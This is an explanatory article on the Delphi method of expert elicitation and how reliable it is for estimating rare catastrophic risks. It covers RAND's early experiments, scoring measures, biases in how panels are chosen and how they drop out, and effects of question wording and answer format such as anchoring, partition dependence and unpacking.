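# The Delphi Method for Estimating Catastrophic Risk, and How Reliable It Is

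## What the Delphi method is and where it came from

The Delphi method is a procedure for getting an estimate from a group of experts, called the panel, without having them meet. The panellists answer a questionnaire privately. A facilitator (one person or a team) summarises the answers without names and sends the summary to the panellists, who read it and answer again. Each such cycle is called a round. After the last round, the facilitator reports a single statistic, usually the median of the final answers, as the group's judgement.

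The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank whose main client was the US Air Force. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces it to a group of logicians and mathematicians who experimented there in the early 1950s to find out how well groups of experts predict. The method is named after the Greek oracle, an association its inventors never much liked. Companies, governments and medical bodies have since used it for tasks ranging from sales forecasts to treatment guidelines. It is a form of structured expert elicitation, which means any procedure with fixed rules for obtaining and combining expert estimates.

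The case for Delphi starts from the faults of committees. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, imagined a decision-maker whose equally competent advisers give different answers, which he took as a practical sign that they were offering opinion rather than solid knowledge. The decision-maker can pick one adviser and ignore the rest, which is dangerous when the answers are opinion, or can convene a committee and ask for its common view. But psychologists had found that a group's opinion tends to follow whoever talks most, and that how much people talk has no significant correlation with how well they know the subject. Discussion also generates what Dalkey called noise, meaning irrelevant or repetitive material that obscures the useful material. Members also feel pressure to compromise because the committee has to produce an answer.

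Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, define Delphi by four features, and each of them answers one of these troubles.

Anonymity keeps one member from dominating the panel. Panellists write their answers alone, so nobody can talk over anyone else. They see each other's arguments without names attached, which keeps the author's rank or reputation from swaying them.

Repeated rounds let panellists revise their estimates, and anonymity lets them do so without losing face, as a committee member would after defending a figure aloud. If a panellist writes 500 in the first round and 300 in the second, the others don't know whose figure the 500 was.

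Delphi uses controlled feedback to reduce noise. Between rounds, the facilitator shows panellists only a summary of everyone's estimates and, in fuller versions, the written reasons behind them, called rationales. Quiet members count as much as loud ones in that summary. But much then depends on the facilitator, who decides what goes into it.

Panellists do not have to compromise, because the group's result is a statistical summary of their answers. A facilitator can compute a median however far apart the answers are. Dalkey did not try to reach unanimity and called a spread of opinions on the final round the normal outcome.

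In the classical procedure, as Rowe and Wright describe it, panellists use the first round to list the issues they think matter, and the facilitator merges their lists into one questionnaire. The panellists give their first numerical estimates in the second round. The facilitator then sends them the median and the quartiles (the points that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers), and they can revise their estimates from the third round on. Those whose estimates fall outside the quartiles may have to explain, still anonymously, why they think the majority is wrong. The rounds end when the answers stabilise. RAND's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a procedure with four questionnaires, in which outliers likewise either defend their answers or re-evaluate them. In Dalkey's version, the facilitator also collects counter-arguments to those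 defences and sends them to the panel.

Few exercises follow this full procedure. Most facilitators write the questions themselves and skip the open first round, many stop after one or two revisions, and laboratory studies often feed back only an average, without reasons. Rowe and Wright concede that, on a harsh reading, the published experiments have tested different techniques under one name. They prefer to see Delphi as a loosely specified method, with the variations between studies helping to show which parts of it work. On either reading, a result about "Delphi" is about the particular set-up tested, so it matters which one a study used.

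### The bombing experiment

RAND had been interested in the quality of expert predictions for some time. One early project tried to combine the forecasts of horse-racing handicappers, which could be checked within a day. In 1949 three RAND employees, Abraham Kaplan, Abraham Girshick and A. L. Skogstad, published a study of predictions about social and technological events. According to *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, a popular history on the German technology news site heise online, Olaf Helmer, a mathematician who had emigrated from Germany, built on this study when he developed the idea of questioning experts in several stages.

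Helmer and Norman Dalkey then asked a panel of seven a question relevant to the Air Force's work: how many atomic bombs would a Soviet planner need to cripple American industry? The bombs were 20-kiloton weapons, the type that had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Four of the panelists were economists, and the others were a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer.

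Their first answers, given anonymously, ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the rounds that followed as questionnaires "in depth" with controlled feedback between them. By the end, the answers ranged from 167 to 360, so the highest was a little more than twice the lowest, compared with a hundred times at the start.

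The report dates from November 1951 and stayed secret for about ten years. The catalogue entry for RAND's edition of the 1963 paper, *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, describes it as an unrestricted abridgement and revision of a report from a series known internally as "Project Delphi".

Nobody has ever found out how many bombs it would have taken, so we cannot tell whether the final, narrower range was nearer the truth than the first one. The experiment also doesn't show why the range narrowed. Dalkey later named three forces that are at work whenever a panel converges: social pressure, rethinking of the problem, and the transfer of information between panellists. Rethinking does not require a panel, since someone who answers a hard question in a hurry and then comes back to it will often give a more moderate figure without help. Anonymity was supposed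 to weaken social pressure, but a milder form survives because a panellist who sees that six colleagues disagree with her can feel the pull of the majority without knowing their names.

Dalkey counted the outline of a model of strategic bombing among the exercise's most valuable by-products, and others later worked it out in detail. The questionnaires had drawn out the experts' reasoning, which readers can inspect and criticise even when they cannot check the final estimate.

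According to heise online, the Air Force, which flew the long-range bombers, welcomed the estimate, and the Navy rejected it. Heise online also reports that Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist and friend of Helmer's, used the study as the basis for his influential 1958 report on the nuclear balance. That may overstate the study's influence, because in 1967 Dalkey, who had run the experiment, knew of no case in which anyone had explicitly used a Delphi to support a specific policy decision. RAND still kept testing the method, and *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) presents the results as part of RAND's continuing study of ways to improve decision-making.

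### Median, spread and score

The same few statistical terms come up when people report or judge a panel's estimates. Suppose seven engineers each estimate the probability that a dam will fail within fifty years, and their answers are 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 10 and 40 per cent.

The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, here 4 per cent. The mean is just over 9 per cent, higher than five of the seven answers, because the single answer of 40 raises it. If that engineer had said 80, the mean would have risen to nearly 15 and the median would have stayed the same. Dalkey reported that the median was the most useful summary RAND had tried. He also listed, among the "tautologies" of group estimation, that the median is at least as good as the answers of half the panel, though those answers may themselves be bad. If the truth lies above the median, everyone who answered at or below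 the median missed by at least as much, and the same argument applies in reverse if the truth lies below.

The *interquartile range* spans the middle half of the estimates. For the seven engineers it is 2 to 10 per cent (conventions differ slightly for small panels). The engineers who said 1 and 40 fall outside it, so a classical facilitator would ask them for their reasons. Suppose the panel reads those reasons and then answers 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 15. The median is still 4, but the interquartile range has shrunk to 2 to 7. Dalkey (1968) found in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that this kind of narrowing happens mainly between the first and second rounds.

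Whether or not the dam fails, the outcome can't show that 4 per cent was the right number, so judging probabilities takes many questions. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who said "10 per cent" on 50 occasions is well calibrated at that level if the event happened on 5 of them. If it happened on 15, her estimate was a third of the actual rate.

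Calibration can flatter a forecaster who knows very little. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who says "30 per cent" every morning has perfect calibration and is no use to anyone deciding about an umbrella. The *Brier score* catches some of this. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

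Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability stated on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 0.8 to something that happens scores 0.04. If she gives 0.3 to something that does not happen, she scores 0.09, for an average of 0.065 over the two questions. Answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25, and the man who always forecasts 30 per cent would score 0.21.

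The last two terms are *accuracy*, which is closeness to the true value, and *repeatability*, which is whether the same panel would give the same estimate later, or a second, comparable panel would give it too. Suppose a country has 300 bridges in need of repair. If one panel estimates 500 in March and 510 in September, and a second panel estimates 490, the estimates are highly repeatable but very inaccurate. If three panels estimate 220, 310 and 380, the estimates are not repeatable, although their average is almost exactly right. Researchers can test repeatability by running a panel twice, but they can't measure accuracy without knowing the true figure.

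Older papers may use "reliability" for a third property, the range of the estimates within a panel. Dalkey meant this when he wrote that processing expert opinion systematically could improve its reliability. The seven bombing experts ended with estimates close together, but that doesn't show what another seven would have estimated.

### Estimating a quantity and agreeing on a policy

The name "Delphi" now covers two rather different activities. One estimates a quantity, such as a number of bombs, a date or the probability of an accident. The quantity has a true value, even if nobody can find it out. The result is the panel's median or some other pooled estimate (a single number or distribution computed from all the answers), and disagreement indicates how uncertain the quantity is. The other kind of Delphi seeks agreement on what to do or recommend. *Finding consensus on frailty assessment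 in acute care through Delphi method* is typical of its use in medicine. In such studies, the rounds continue until the panel meets a consensus criterion, a level of agreement that the organisers fix in advance, such as three-quarters of the panel endorsing an item. A guideline has no true value to compare it with, so the panel can succeed on its own terms without being accurate about anything.

The method's aim has been ambiguous from the beginning. Dalkey and Helmer said it sought the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts, but four years later Dalkey accepted a spread of opinions. Treating consensus as the goal has since become common. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, a bibliometric study from 2023, defines the method by its goal of exploring whether experts agree, and lists stability, consensus or a preset number of rounds as reasons to stop. Seeking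 consensus is reasonable for a guideline committee, but it can harm an estimate of risk, because a facilitator who keeps going until the panel agrees brings back the pressure to compromise that the method was meant to remove. Rowe and Wright warn that adding rounds to force a consensus is a mistake if panellists have good grounds for settling on different forecasts.

Several variants don't fit neatly into this division. "Modified Delphi" is a loose label for almost any departure from the classical form, and it is the frailty study's own label for its method. A real-time Delphi has no separate rounds. Panellists log in to a website at any time, see the current median, interquartile range and rationales, and can keep changing their answers until the organiser closes the site. Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease published a design of this kind in 2006, after the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had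 asked for a faster way to collect judgements. RealKM's *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* explains that participants in RAND's online system ExpertLens answer questions, debate the results anonymously on a moderated message board, then answer the same questions again. In the nominal group technique, a close relative of Delphi, panellists talk openly between estimates and only the final judgement is private. The policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff introduced in 1970, is designed to bring out several opposing views of a question.

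### Why rare catastrophes attract the method

People usually estimate a risk by counting past cases. Insurers, for example, know how often houses burn down because many have. But a catastrophic outcome, meaning harm above some stated threshold such as a number of deaths, may have few past cases or none, and the absence of cases is weak evidence about the risk. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a century will pass without it. If the annual chance is 1 in 10,000, that rises to 99 per cent. A century without the disaster is therefore likely in both cases, even though one risk is ten times the other, and a new technology doesn't have even a century of history to examine.

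Dalkey observed that where data are lacking, a formal model is usually lacking too. That leaves the partial knowledge of people who have studied pieces of the problem. He thought Delphi was unusually good at bringing out the unstated models these people rely on. *Ideometrics*, a December 2025 article, still recommends Delphi for settings with little empirical data, where expert judgement is essential.

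The same scarcity makes the results hard to test. Dalkey found that the median moved towards the truth more often than not when answers could be checked, but for other questions he claimed only that opinions converge. Checking the calibration of a panel that says "1 per cent" would take hundreds of comparable questions with known outcomes, and there are not hundreds of comparable catastrophes.

A government that considers spending $10 million a year on a precaution against a $100 billion disaster has to judge, if it goes by expected losses alone, whether the precaution lowers the yearly probability by at least 1 in 10,000. Even if it never names a number, its decision to buy the precaution or not implies an answer. A Delphi panel at least states its estimate and reasons openly, so others can dispute them. As early as 1964, RAND asked a panel about the likelihood of another major war, and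 in 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study of catastrophic risks from AI.

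## Who sits on the panel

The facilitator influences a Delphi estimate before anyone answers a question, by deciding what counts as an expert, finding a list of people who qualify and inviting some of them. Some accept, and some of those drop out before the last round. If people who see a large risk are more likely to be selected, accept and stay than people who see a small one, the panel's estimate will be higher than the field's. If they are less likely to, it will be lower.

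### Finding the experts

*Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968), a RAND outline of the method, lists several ways to judge whether someone is an expert: standing among peers, years of experience, access to relevant information, and the person's own view of his competence. These tests can pick different people. For the risk of a reactor accident, years of experience might favour engineers who have run plants, while access to information might favour regulators who read every incident report. If the engineers think accidents are less likely than the regulators do, the choice of test changes the panel's median estimate. Nearly forty years later, Baker and colleagues (2006) complained in *How expert are the experts?* that the literature failed to debate how to define an expert in practice.

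The facilitator then needs a sampling frame, the list of people from which to choose the panel, such as the members of a professional society or everyone who has published on the subject. Brown describes a forecast for which the company TRW asked 27 of its own technologists what technical events to expect over the next twenty years. That frame suited a firm planning its products, but the forecast would have reflected any belief common within the firm.

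If the facilitator drew panellists at random from a good list of experts, they could at least estimate how far the panel's median is likely to stray from the list's. Dalkey thought that small advisory groups are probably never random samples of the available experts. Sackman, a RAND researcher, explains in his hostile review *Delphi Critique* (1975) that organisers are tempted to invite acquaintances, and people those acquaintances recommend, because this is quicker and fewer of them refuse. Such panellists tend to think alike, and some may have a stake in promoting the field. Sackman expected people to give over-optimistic forecasts for technologies they wanted. A similar stake could lower estimates of catastrophic risk if the panellists build the dangerous technology, or raise them if their funding depends on concern about it.

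Asking colleagues to nominate panellists can be less impartial than it looks. *Group Judgment Technology*, the plan for a research project that Dalkey led in the early 1970s, warns that people tend to nominate experts who agree with them. Suppose a field is evenly split over whether a risk is serious, and the facilitator starts with five people who think it is. Each nominates one more person, and those five nominate another five. If people choose someone on their own side 70 per cent of the time, then on average 70 per cent of the first five nominees will think the risk is serious, and 58 per cent of the second five. The bias shrinks with each round, but on average about 76 per cent of the full panel of 15 will still think the risk is serious.

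### Self-rated competence

A facilitator can also issue an open call and let people decide whether they are expert enough to answer. RAND's experiments on self-ratings help show how far to trust that judgement. In the procedure Brown describes, panellists read all the questions, then rate their relative competence on each from 1 (highest) to 4. The facilitator can then give more weight to panellists who rate themselves highly, or drop the others.

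Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964) tried computing a consensus from such self-ratings in *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*. This is probably the test that Brown later called "Twenty Questions", in which RAND staff estimated figures like those in an almanac. One group answered four questionnaires with feedback, and a control group answered two without it. Feedback brought the answers closer together, but on the second round the feedback group was no more accurate than the control group. This result doesn't show whether people who rate themselves highly estimate better.

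Dalkey tested this in 1968 with students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They answered sets of about twenty almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965, and in several of the experiments they also rated their confidence or competence, generally from 1 to 5. He expected students with high self-ratings to be more accurate than the group as a whole, but this was not generally true in any of the experiments. The correlation between self-rating and accuracy varied by group, from a negligible 0.07 to a substantial 0.65.

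In a more favourable follow-up, *The Delphi Method, III*, Dalkey, Brown and Samuel Cochran tested whether self-ratings could pick out more accurate subgroups, and reported significant improvements from their "proper use". Sackman objected to the rules of the analysis, which required at least seven people in both the high and the low subgroup and no overlap between their ratings, and so excluded many of the subgroups. He thought the researchers had chosen these rules after seeing the data and so might have been picking up chance patterns. *Group Judgment Technology* nonetheless counts selection by self-rating among the changes that improved estimates much more than anonymous feedback did, though on individual questions it reports only a small, statistically significant correlation between self-rated competence and accuracy. The follow-up's result would need repeating with rules fixed in advance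 before a facilitator could rely on it.

The self-ratings were more useful when averaged over the whole panel. When two groups answered the same questions, their average self-ratings agreed closely, with a mean correlation of 0.81, and groups made smaller errors on questions where their average rating was high. The median answer was typically off by about 15 per cent where students rated themselves highly and gave similar answers, and by a factor of more than five where ratings were low and answers widely spread.

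Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, repeated the exercise with events that had not happened yet. They divided 151 students into eight groups and asked for forecasts from under one month to about six months ahead. The correlation between a group's average self-rating and its error was −0.60, compared with −0.46 for almanac questions. A panel's self-ratings can therefore help a facilitator identify its less reliable answers, even if they are a poor guide to which panellists to trust. But the subjects were students, and their answers could be checked. Nobody can verify that the same relation holds for the probability of an unprecedented disaster, where even experienced panellists have had no chance to learn from their mistakes. Some facilitators prefer to test the experts on seed questions with known answers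 and weight them by their scores.

### Experts and lay people

Sackman doubted that Delphi needed experts. He gathered studies in which people with different levels of expertise answered the same questions, and concluded that any reasonably informed group would give much the same answers.

The closest thing to a direct comparison of experts and lay people was a two-round Delphi on the future of communications services in the home, which Bedford ran for Bell Canada in 1972. He gave a long questionnaire to 26 experts in fields such as communications and consumer behaviour, and to 25 housewives, and found "remarkably few differences" between them. In Cleveland in 1969, Reisman and colleagues had lay people and experts rate 250 packages of social services, and the two sets of ratings correlated highly. Sackman also asked his own graduate students to rank future technical advances by when they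 would arrive. Their rankings correlated at about 0.70 with those of a 1964 RAND expert panel, though the students had about six more years of news to draw on and he did not run the exercise as a controlled experiment.

All of these comparisons measure agreement between the groups, and two groups can agree while both are wrong. The topics may also have favoured the lay people, since a housewife in 1972 knew a good deal about what a household would use, perhaps more than some of the experts did. Welty (1974), in *The necessity, sufficiency and desirability of experts as value forecasters*, also argued from a series of comparative studies that experts are unnecessary, but his claim covers forecasts of what people will value, which are very different from technical estimates such as the failure rate of a cooling pump.

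Two of Sackman's cases checked answers against events. In a RAND study that preceded Delphi, Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick gave 26 people a questionnaire on 152 social and technological events. The half who did better on a general-knowledge test got 56 per cent of the short-term predictions right, against 50 per cent for the other half. In 1966 Robert Campbell compared two graduate seminars forecasting 16 economic indicators. The seminar with more professional forecasting experience was more accurate in 20 comparisons and less accurate in 10, with two ties. If the seminars had been equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten.

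Sackman treated these results as marginal at best, but the better-informed group did better in both, and samples this small would often fail to reveal a real but moderate advantage. The results are therefore stronger evidence against an enormous benefit from expertise on such questions than against any benefit at all.

Philip Tetlock's much larger study of political forecasting, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), had similar results. Specialists forecast little better inside their own fields than outside them. They did better than undergraduates given only a brief summary of the facts, but worse than simple statistical extrapolations. The forecasters answered alone, so the study did not test Delphi, but it suggests that some knowledge of a subject helps and that, in politics, further specialisation soon stops improving forecasts.

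A catastrophe usually involves questions of several kinds. Whether a government would evacuate a city in time is close to what Tetlock studied, while an engineer knows more than a historian about whether a containment vessel would hold at a given pressure. There is a case for having both on the panel. Dalkey argued that even the best-informed member lacks some information that others have, so less knowledgeable members can add something if the procedure brings it out. He also found that they were more likely to improve their answers in later rounds, and concluded that including them did little harm.

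### When the worried are likelier to answer

Self-selection can also bias estimates of catastrophic risk upward, because people who think a danger is large have more reason to make a career of studying it and to answer a questionnaire about it.

Suppose that in a field of 100 people, 20 put the probability that a certain technology will kill more than a million people this century at 10 per cent, and 80 put it at 0.1 per cent. If the facilitator invites everyone, and 60 per cent of the worried group but only 10 per cent of the rest accept, the panel will have 12 worried members and 8 others.

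| Who answers | Say 10% | Say 0.1% | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole field | 20 | 80 | 2.08% | 0.1% |
| 60% of the worried, 10% of the rest | 12 | 8 | 6.04% | 10% |
| 30% of the worried, 10% of the rest | 6 | 8 | 4.34% | 0.1% |

With the first set of acceptance rates, the panel's mean is about three times the field's, and its median is a hundred times the field's. The median does worse than the mean here because the worried engineers are a majority of the panel, though it protects well against one engineer with an extreme answer. In this field, the worried engineers become a majority once they are more than four times as likely to accept as the others. When they are three times as likely, as in the last row, the median stays at 0.1 per cent, but the mean is twice the field's.

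If the facilitator knew the acceptance rates of the two groups, she could correct the result by counting each worried panellist as 1/0.6 people and each of the others as 1/0.1, which restores the original 20 worried people and 80 others. Usually she knows only that 20 of the 100 accepted. To estimate the rates, she could ask everyone on the list one short question about the risk before inviting anyone, or follow up with a random sample of those who declined.

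Correcting the panel to match the field assumes that the field's opinion is the better guide. The specialists can reasonably reply that the twenty may say 10 per cent because they have studied the danger, while the eighty may say 0.1 per cent because they have not and it sounds unlikely. The correction would then replace informed estimates with first impressions.

How much weight this reply deserves depends on how the specialists came to their view. Someone who raised their estimate from 0.1 to 10 per cent after years of work has probably learned something relevant, but someone who already believed 10 per cent on entering the field may have learned a great deal about the subject without ever testing that belief. People who looked into the danger and found little may also have moved on to other work, leaving a biased sample of those who examined the evidence. Sackman cites two 1938 studies,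 by Cantril and McGregor, with more than 600 respondents between them. In these studies, predictions of complex social events followed people's values and attitudes and did not differ significantly between laymen and professionals.

Delphi panellists exchange reasons, which partly tests whether generalists give low estimates because they lack the specialists' evidence. Specialists who have such evidence can put it in their rationales, and a mixed panel should then move towards their estimates. If the generalists read the evidence and stay at 0.1 per cent, unfamiliarity with it does not explain their low estimates, though they may still have failed to appreciate its significance. The same argument arises when domain experts and superforecasters disagree about existential risk.

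Selection can also lower an estimate. If the panel is drawn from people who design or operate the technology, those who thought it intolerably dangerous may have left the profession or never joined it. A facilitator who suspects selection in both directions can recruit from several populations and report each group's median, so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on who was asked.

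### Panel size and dropout

Larger panels are more accurate on average, at least up to 29 members, the largest size Dalkey examined. He drew groups of various sizes at random from his students' answers and found that the average error of their medians fell as the groups grew, and was still falling at 29. Larger groups also gave more repeatable results. When he drew pairs of groups and compared their medians over twenty questions, the medians agreed more closely as the groups grew.

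Both results depend on random draws. In the field of 100 above, a random panel of five has about a 5 per cent chance of containing three or more worried members, and so of reporting a median of 10 per cent. With a random panel of 15, the chance of a worried majority is below 0.5 per cent. But if people select themselves at the rates in the example, a field of 1,000 yields a panel of 200 with the same mean of 6.04 per cent and the same median of 10 per cent. A second facilitator who recruited in the same way would get about the same figures, so the estimate would be repeatable but still misrepresent the field. A panel of 272, the number in the 2025 study of AI risk, is large enough to make random error small, but its size does not show who declined. Dalkey's students also made larger errors than random scatter around the truth would produce. He took this as a sign of bias, which adding more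 students of the same kind would not remove.

Panels then shrink between rounds. Sackman reports that two Delphi practitioners, Murray Turoff and Joseph Martino, were alarmed enough by dropout to recommend paying panellists. Sackman suspected that famous experts attract other members but may work less hard on the questionnaire than younger, lesser-known ones. Recruiting acquaintances is one way to reduce dropout, but it makes the panel narrower.

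Dropout does the most damage when it is related to the answers. The classical procedure can cause this, because only people far from the median have to defend their estimates in writing. Suppose the engineer who gave 40 per cent in the earlier dam example decides this is too much trouble and leaves. The remaining answers are 1, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 10 per cent. The mean falls from just over 9 to 4, the median from 4 to 3, and the interquartile range shrinks from 2–10 to 2–5. The panel seems to have moved towards agreement on a lower risk, although nobody has revised an estimate.

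A facilitator can check for this because she has the first-round answers of everyone who left. She can compare them with the first-round answers of those who stayed to see whether the two groups differed at the start, though this doesn't show how those who left would have revised their answers. She can also compare answers across rounds using only the people who finished. In the dam example, their median was 3 per cent in the first round too, so the entire apparent fall came from one resignation.

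## How the question is put and a small probability is stated

The wording of a question and the form of the answer can change an estimate of a rare catastrophe by several orders of magnitude, even when the same people answer. This can happen with small probabilities because 1 per cent and 1 in a million both mean "very unlikely" to most people, although the first is 10,000 times the second.

### An answerable question

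If a facilitator asks "Will AI cause a catastrophe?", one panellist may think of a stock market crash and another of human extinction. If the first says 30 per cent and the second 1 per cent, they may not disagree. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, name two conditions for measuring a forecast's accuracy. The event must be defined well enough for people to tell whether it happened, and the forecaster must give a numerical probability.

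Words convey a probability less reliably than a number does. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman recounts that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30 per cent, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The writer expected this to be read as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

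To make the question about AI answerable, the facilitator has to fix the event, the harm threshold, the period, the conditions that panellists should assume, and who would judge the outcome. One possible version is:

> What is the probability that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2050, the use or the autonomous actions of AI systems cause more than 1 million deaths within twelve months? Count a death only if it would not have happened without the AI systems. Assume that governments adopt no AI laws beyond those in force on 1 January 2027. Three epidemiologists, whom the facilitator names in advance, will decide by majority vote whether this happened, using published estimates of deaths.

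Under this wording, an epidemic that a terrorist starts with a chatbot's help counts if the judges think he would have failed without it.

Estimates depend heavily on the threshold of harm in the question. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only a 3 per cent chance that it would cause extinction. A single threshold also leaves out harms that a panel may care about, such as a permanent dictatorship that kills few people. Facilitators can ask about several levels of harm instead. The 2025 study of 272 experts used a five-level scale.

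The period a question covers matters because a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 comes to about 10 per cent over a century. Two panellists who hold the same view could give very different numbers if one is thinking of a year and the other of a century.

If the facilitator doesn't ask panellists to assume that no new laws will be passed, one who thinks AI is very dangerous but expects strict regulation may give the same answer as one who thinks it is harmless. The assumption separates those views, but it also makes the answer less useful as a forecast, since governments probably will pass more laws. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, generally read risk estimates as assuming "business as usual", meaning that people keep reducing the risk about as much as they do now. They suspect that this assumption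 overstates future risk. To get both a forecast and a measure of the danger without new laws, a facilitator can ask the question with and without the assumption about laws.

If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to judge whether it had happened. For smaller catastrophes, naming the people who would judge the outcome is useful even if nobody will ever score the panel, because the facilitator then has to decide what evidence would settle the question.

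### Anchors, percentages and odds

An anchor is a starting number that people adjust too little when they make an estimate. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65, even though the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question.

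The examples in a questionnaire and the format of the answer can also act as anchors. The researchers behind the tournament found a very large effect of this kind when they surveyed the public. Ezra Karger, who led the work, describes the survey in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Respondents first gave their estimates as percentages. The researchers later gave the same people about ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

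| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | First median divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The researchers changed both the format and the examples, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. A follow-up suggests that the examples mattered. When the researchers removed the least likely examples, several respondents chose the lowest remaining number. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name". If so, neither that number nor the earlier 2 per cent measured what they believed.

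The lower figures are not obviously better. Experts have put the yearly probability of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion, or roughly 1 in 13 million by 2100. The public's second estimate for extinction from all causes, 1 in 15 million, is slightly lower than that. But percentages also have an anchoring problem, because someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" will naturally write 1 or 2. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was optimistic about the risk of human extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15 per cent.

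At the time of the interview, Karger's team had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters (generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments). Their estimates would probably shift less than the public's did, because many of them have already settled on a number or are used to working with probabilities. But even a tenfold shift would matter, since AI specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by roughly that much.

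### Answer boxes and named causes

People who know little about the possible outcomes tend to give each an equal share of the probability, so the probability they give any one outcome depends on how many they have in mind. Psychologists call this partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. They found the effect in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

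Wording alone can change how many outcomes people consider. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week tend to think of two possibilities, yes and no, while those asked whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday tend to think of seven. Ding and Feldman's *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* summarises the 2003 experiments in which Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich first tested this. On questions of this kind, 49 per cent of people who got the second wording answered with exactly the equal share (one in seven for the days of the week), compared with 19 per cent of those who got the first. The effect remained when people had some information. After reading part of a recommendation letter, people gave a job candidate a median 40 per cent chance of success under the two-way wording and 23 per cent under the wording that brought the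 other candidates to mind.

Those experiments had only 20 to 74 people in each group. Ding and Feldman repeated four of them with 603 Americans and found a weaker effect in most of the judgement questions. They did not consistently find the effect in the experiment where people chose between bets.

Even a weak pull towards equal shares is serious when the true probability is small. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* contains a model in which a judgement mixes a person's evidence about an event with a prior belief that all the outcomes are equally likely. A simple version is:

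judged probability = (1 − w) × b + w × (1/n)

Here b is the probability that the person's evidence supports, n is the number of outcomes, and w is the weight on equal shares. Suppose b is 0.1 per cent and w is only 0.05. With two answer boxes ("catastrophe" and "no catastrophe"), the judged probability is 2.6 per cent. With five boxes, one of them for the catastrophe, it is 1.1 per cent, and with ten it is 0.6 per cent. All three answers are too high, and the highest is about four times the lowest because of how many boxes the facilitator chose.

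If the boxes split the catastrophe itself, the error grows in the other direction. Suppose a facilitator offers one box for "fewer than 1 million deaths" and four for higher tolls. If equal shares again have a weight of 0.05, they alone add 4 percentage points to the total for more than 1 million deaths.

Naming the causes of an event can have a similar effect. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) studied this with fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. Their tree listed reasons why a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem, with a last branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full tree attributed about 8 per cent of starting failures to that last branch. Another group saw the tree with three of the main branches removed. They should have raised "all other problems" to about 47 per cent to cover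 the missing causes, but they gave it only 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for the missing causes.

In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler developed this into a general account called support theory. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events, and a description that lists specific cases usually brings more evidence to mind. Tversky and Koehler asked some students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58 per cent. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73 per cent.

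Giving panellists a list of possible causes of extinction may remind them of dangers they had forgotten, which would improve the estimate. It may also inflate the total, because people are reluctant to write less than 1 per cent for any one cause. Ten causes at 1 per cent each come to nearly 10 per cent, whatever the panellist thinks of the overall risk. According to Beard and colleagues, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed this "unpacking bias" among the reasons to treat their own survey of experts on global catastrophes with caution.

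Detail can also lower an estimate. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, discuss experiments in which people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each pathway to it, and examine whether people had simply misunderstood the probabilities. Procedure therefore matters when a panel estimates a scenario step by step, because naming routes to a disaster tends to raise the total, while seeing a small probability for each route may lower it.

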